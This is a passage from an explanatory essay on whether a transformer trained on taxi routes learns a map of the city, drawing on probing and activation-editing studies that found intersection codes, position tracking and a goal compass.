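The researchers also tried to draw the street map that the random-walk model's routes implied. The map had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and many that could exist only as flyovers above other streets. Random errors didn't seem to explain this, because when the researchers added them to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the models had not learned a coherent map of the city.

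In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the random-walk model and found a much better map than its routes had suggested. They identified a direction in activation space for almost every intersection. They then replaced the code for the taxi's current intersection with the code for an intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the model chose the turn that led from the new intersection to the destination. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when they substituted the codes for random intersections.

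The model encodes streets as well as places. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted the code for one intersection and gave the model a turn to make, the code for the correct next intersection grew most for 77% of the streets they tested. These links resemble those between a rat's place cells. The model also relies on its earlier position codes to track its position. On rides of about 30 turns, removing those codes cut the accuracy of decoding the current intersection from 99.8% to 14.8%.

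The model's bad routes came largely from losing track of its position on this map. Thousands of intersection codes share a small part of activation space, so when the signal for the true position weakens, the code for another intersection can replace it. This happened most on long rides that were still far from the destination, which are very rare in the training data. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position code after every turn, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success under detours rose from 63% to 72%. So the map drawn from the model's routes poorly reflected what the model had encoded. The original verdict holds up better for the other two models, in which Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode fewer than one intersection in five.

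Beckmann and colleagues argue that the random-walk model meets the philosophical conditions for a structural representation, because its codes match the street network and the model uses them. Their case is good for which intersection a turn leads to, but weaker for distance and compass direction. A probe can read latitude and longitude off the intersection codes almost perfectly, but the codes cluster more by which turns are legal than by where the intersections are. Beckmann and colleagues say they haven't shown that the model uses the geographic layout.

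They did find that the model uses direction. A circular code, which they call a goal compass, tracks the bearing from the current intersection to the destination. When they set this code to a different bearing, the taxi headed that way, with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed it, more than 99% of turns were still legal, but the model reached only 23% of the most distant destinations, down from 94%.

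A bearing is a relation between two places, so this model encodes such a relation and depends on it. Nobody has shown the same for a language model and real cities. Nobody knows how this model arrives at the bearing, either. It might compare two positions on the encoded layout, or it might have stored a rough bearing for each pair of neighbourhoods. To find out, researchers could shift the taxi's position code along the directions that encode latitude and longitude, without turning it into the code for another intersection. If the destination is ten blocks north and they shift the taxi ten blocks east, a model that works from the layout should turn its compass 45 degrees, from north to northwest.
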